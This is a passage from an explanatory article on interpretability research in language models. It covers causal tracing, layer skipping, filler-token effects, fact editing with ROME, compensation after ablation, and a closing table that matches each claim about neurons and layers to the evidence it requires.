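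Late layers at the final position also had strong effects, which Meng and colleagues call unsurprising. The model computes its prediction from the last vector at that position, so restoring that vector always brings back the full original probability. A strong effect there therefore doesn't show where the model worked out the answer. The middle layers at the subject are more informative because the architecture doesn't require them to have such a strong effect.

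The layer at which information reaches the final position seems to vary with the task. One informal experiment applied the same method to about 40 prompts in GPT-2 XL. For strings the model can recite, such as ".co.uk" or the digits of pi, the effect moved from the noisy token to the final position at around layers 7 to 13. For familiar English phrases like "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia" it moved at around layers 15 to 22, and for facts such as the capital of Wales at around layers 25 to 35. The recited strings were also easier for the model and usually had fewer words between the noisy token and the end. Checks on a few prompts suggested that distance made little difference, but difficulty is harder to separate from the kind of task. If the pattern holds, the model does not finish gathering information at a fixed layer.

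Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found a clearer division in newer models. They gave 144 questions of the form "Two months from March is" to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and tried to change the answers in two ways. Moving the vector at the input month towards that of another month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Moving the vector at the final position towards the average for questions with a different answer worked mainly in the last third.

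Changes at the input month stopped working roughly ten layers before the end, though the architecture alone would make them fail only after the last layer. This suggests that attention had already copied what the answer required to the final position. The weak effect of changes at the final position in early layers is less informative. All the questions end in the same word, so the final vectors in those layers may hardly differ between answers, and moving one towards another would change very little.

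Haim and McNamee also changed only the length of the vectors. This failed in every layer, while changing only the direction at the final position still worked in late layers. A late stripe that mostly lengthens the residual-stream vector, as the entropy neurons' stripes do, should therefore have little effect on which month the model names. The study covers only one kind of question, and its sharp division at two thirds may not hold for others.

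### How much do late layers contribute to the answer?

If attention has done most of its copying before the late layers, late-layer activity at earlier positions should hardly affect the answer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested this in *Attend First, Consolidate Later* by replacing the vectors of all tokens except the current one with random vectors of the same length at a chosen layer. On 194 questions about capital cities, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B did as well as before if the replacement came in roughly the top 30% of layers. The feedforward neurons above that point received meaningless input at every earlier position, so any stripes there did not carry information the model needed to name the capital.

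In a more specific test, they replaced the vectors for "Italy" in "What is the capital of Italy?" with those for "France" from another prompt. The model answered "Paris" when they made the swap before a certain layer, but still answered "Rome" when they made it in the top third of the layers.

Other tasks were more sensitive. When Llemma 7B, a mathematics model, added single-digit numbers, the random vectors were harmless only in about the top 10% of layers. Removing attention from the upper layers altogether reduced its performance on these sums to chance. Mistral never regained its normal score on questions about a passage when the earlier positions contained random vectors. Copying each earlier token's vector unchanged through the upper layers did less damage, but Mistral still needed normal processing up to layer 30 of 32. Whether a model needs its late layers at earlier positions can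 therefore depend on the task.

Csordás and colleagues found much the same division in Llama 3.1 70B, mainly on grade-school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at all positions up to a chosen point and measured how much this changed the later layers' outputs at the following positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few special layers near the top. The measure takes the largest change over several prompts and positions, so it should have detected even occasional use of these layers. But when they included the current position, nearly all layers mattered for the prediction. The second half of the model seems to do important work on each token's own prediction but produce little that later tokens use.

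This also explains why some studies find that late layers matter most. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) skipped whole layers of vision-language models on written mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH500) and located most of the reasoning in the late layers. But skipping a late layer at every position also disrupts the current prediction for every token of the answer, and one wrong token can spoil a long calculation. The result therefore shows that the model needs its late layers to write a correct solution, but not that the reasoning happens there.

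*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) used a more specific test, removing one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer and measuring the change. Later layers depended more on the middle layers' contributions than on those of the outer layers. The paper concludes that middle layers do more to transform information, while outer layers do more to preserve and route it. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that many late layers of protein models can also be skipped at earlier positions with only minor effects on later positions, so the pattern extends beyond human language.

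Damage near the output can be particularly misleading about where computation occurs. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) divided the vector at the last position into parts that depend on pairs of inputs and a part that depends on all three inputs jointly. Removing the three-way part near the final layers reduced accuracy almost to chance. However, if the answer depends on all three inputs, the vector that the model reads it from must contain a three-way part, no matter where the model produced that part. The order of the effects is more informative, because removing the part for the first two inputs did damage at an earlier depth, as one would expect if the model combined those two before adding the third.

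Even the share of its depth that a model uses depends on the measure. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared three ways of finding the point after which layers only refine what is already there. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, they give these results on grade-school mathematics:

| Sign that refinement has begun | Share of layers before that point |
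|---|---|
| Layers begin to strengthen what is in the residual stream instead of erasing it | 73% |
| The logit-lens prediction is halfway from its greatest distance to the final one | 92% |
| More than 30% of the top five tokens match the final ones | 95% |

Each measure gives fairly similar shares for models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and for problems of different difficulty, but the measures give conflicting results on whether the last quarter of the model is mostly refinement. They can also be erratic, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the second measure put the turning point for a small reasoning model at layer 1 on grade-school mathematics and layer 20 on a test of everyday language understanding. A late turning point by the logit lens may mean only that earlier layers represent the answer in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

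### A signal spread over many positions

So far, the most important positions have been the subject and the end of the prompt, but some computations may use many positions at once. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) inserted filler, such as a list of animals, between a question and its answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them, but it still raised the accuracy of many models, by up to 13 percentage points.

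To find out how, the researchers compared two fillers in Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers, on a task that involves counting variables in code. A list of animals helped a lot, while the Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. The researchers then ran the model with the Fibonacci filler and copied in the vectors from the animal run, one layer at a time. Between layers 0 and 30, this recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy. Copying the vector at a single position was not enough, so the useful signal seems to be spread across the whole list. When the two fillers were combined, fifty tokens of animals followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

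Activity across many positions might be a meaningful sign of this kind of computation, but the signal arises in early layers, not late ones. Copying the vectors from the animal list made the model worse from layer 70 upwards. This also shows that late vectors at earlier positions can affect an answer, if only by disrupting it.

Baherwani and colleagues caution that the filler's early vectors may direct later computation without containing any intermediate results. A simple classifier could predict the correct answer better from the animal positions than from the Fibonacci ones, but the model may not use the information the classifier finds. On multiplication problems without worked examples, the filler helped even when its tokens could not attend to the question, so the model cannot have been working on the problem at those positions. The benefit may come from changes in attention or position.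 Neuron values at the filler positions could have formed perfect stripes even though no part of the multiplication took place there.

### Objections to localisation

Even a successful intervention may not show where a model stores or computes something. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether causal tracing identifies the best layer for changing a fact. They edited facts with ROME, which Meng and colleagues developed along with causal tracing. ROME treats the neuron values at the subject's last token as a key, and changes the down projection of one feedforward block so that this key produces a different output. After a successful edit, the model might say that the Space Needle is in Paris.

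Hase and colleagues tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that edits worked no better in layers where the tracing effect for that fact was large. They should have worked better there if tracing showed where a fact was stored. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

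Part of the explanation may be that edits worked in almost every layer, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. The last layer is an exception because ROME acts mainly at the subject's last token, and a change at that position in the last layer cannot reach the end of the prompt. The success of edits in so many layers also fits Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

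The choice of layer predicts editing success far better than tracing does, even when the editing task resembles tracing. Hase and colleagues used such tasks to test the reply that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing measures which vectors carry the information behind an answer, while editing measures where new weights can override it, and a later layer can override what an earlier one wrote. In the task closest to tracing, they edited the model to give the correct answer despite a noisy subject, and tracing had only some relation to success. The objection is therefore sound for editing. A trace is evidence about how information flows through the model on one prompt, and claims about storage need other support.

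Traces are also less precise than they look, because researchers often restore several adjacent layers at once. *But is it really in Rome?* points out that a version that restores ten layers cannot identify a single layer as the source of a fact.

Another problem is that a model may compensate when part of it is removed. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 logits, and one neuron supplies 3 of them. If an experimenter removes that neuron and one in a later layer adds 2.5 in response, the lead falls only to 3.5, so the first neuron appears to contribute 0.5. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) reports an ambiguous case in Mamba, a language model without attention. Removing all of layer 39's connections except those at the last token lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. Either those connections were mostly unnecessary or something else compensated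 for their removal.

An experimenter can separate a neuron's own effect from later neurons' responses to its removal by holding those later neurons at their original values. Neurons in the same feedforward block cannot respond to one another's removal, because they all calculate their values at a position from the same vector. Only the final normalisation follows the last feedforward block. The tiny effect of removing neuron 2123 from the last layer of GPT-2 Small therefore cannot be due to a backup neuron that switched on in response, although other neurons may already have been making the same contribution.

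A neuron's apparent meaning can also be misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 that what a neuron seemed to represent changed with the dataset. For example, the text that activates a neuron most strongly might all be about fruit in a collection of recipes, but about paint colours in a collection of product reviews. Either label would be wrong as a general description, yet a stripe on a prompt about fruit would seem to confirm the fruit label. Using several datasets makes this mistake less likely, as does looking at moderate activations along with the strongest.

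Testing on other tasks also helps show what neurons do. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons that seemed most important for each of 46 tasks, then removed them and tested the models on the other 45. Removing neurons for one language task reduced performance by 20.4% on other language tasks but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. The models' grammar got worse but they kept most of their reasoning ability, which is good evidence that those neurons have a fairly specific role. None of the 2,070 comparisons between tasks depended on whether the neurons fired at every token.

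### The evidence that each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| These neurons are active throughout the prompt | Their values at every position, with a stated threshold and a fair sample of neurons | A plot of the most active neurons |
| They are active because of this prompt | Much less activity on other prompts of similar length | A single prompt |
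| They respond to its subject | Activity on other texts about that subject, from several datasets, and little on texts about other subjects | The strongest examples from one dataset |
| They affect the next token | A larger change in the prediction when an experimenter alters them than when the experimenter alters comparable neurons | Large values |
| Their values at earlier positions affect the next token | A change in the prediction when an experimenter alters only those positions, which is impossible in the last layer | Ablation at all positions together |
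| They matter for this task in particular | More damage to this task than to others | Damage to this task alone |
| This layer carries the information behind the answer | A matching change in the answer when an experimenter copies the layer's vector from another run, at a stated position | A classifier that can read the answer from the vector |
| This layer computes the answer | The layer's input contains what the answer depends on but not yet the answer. Copying only what the layer adds brings the answer into another run, and removing it takes the answer away. Both results hold for many prompts | A large loss of accuracy after damage near the output |
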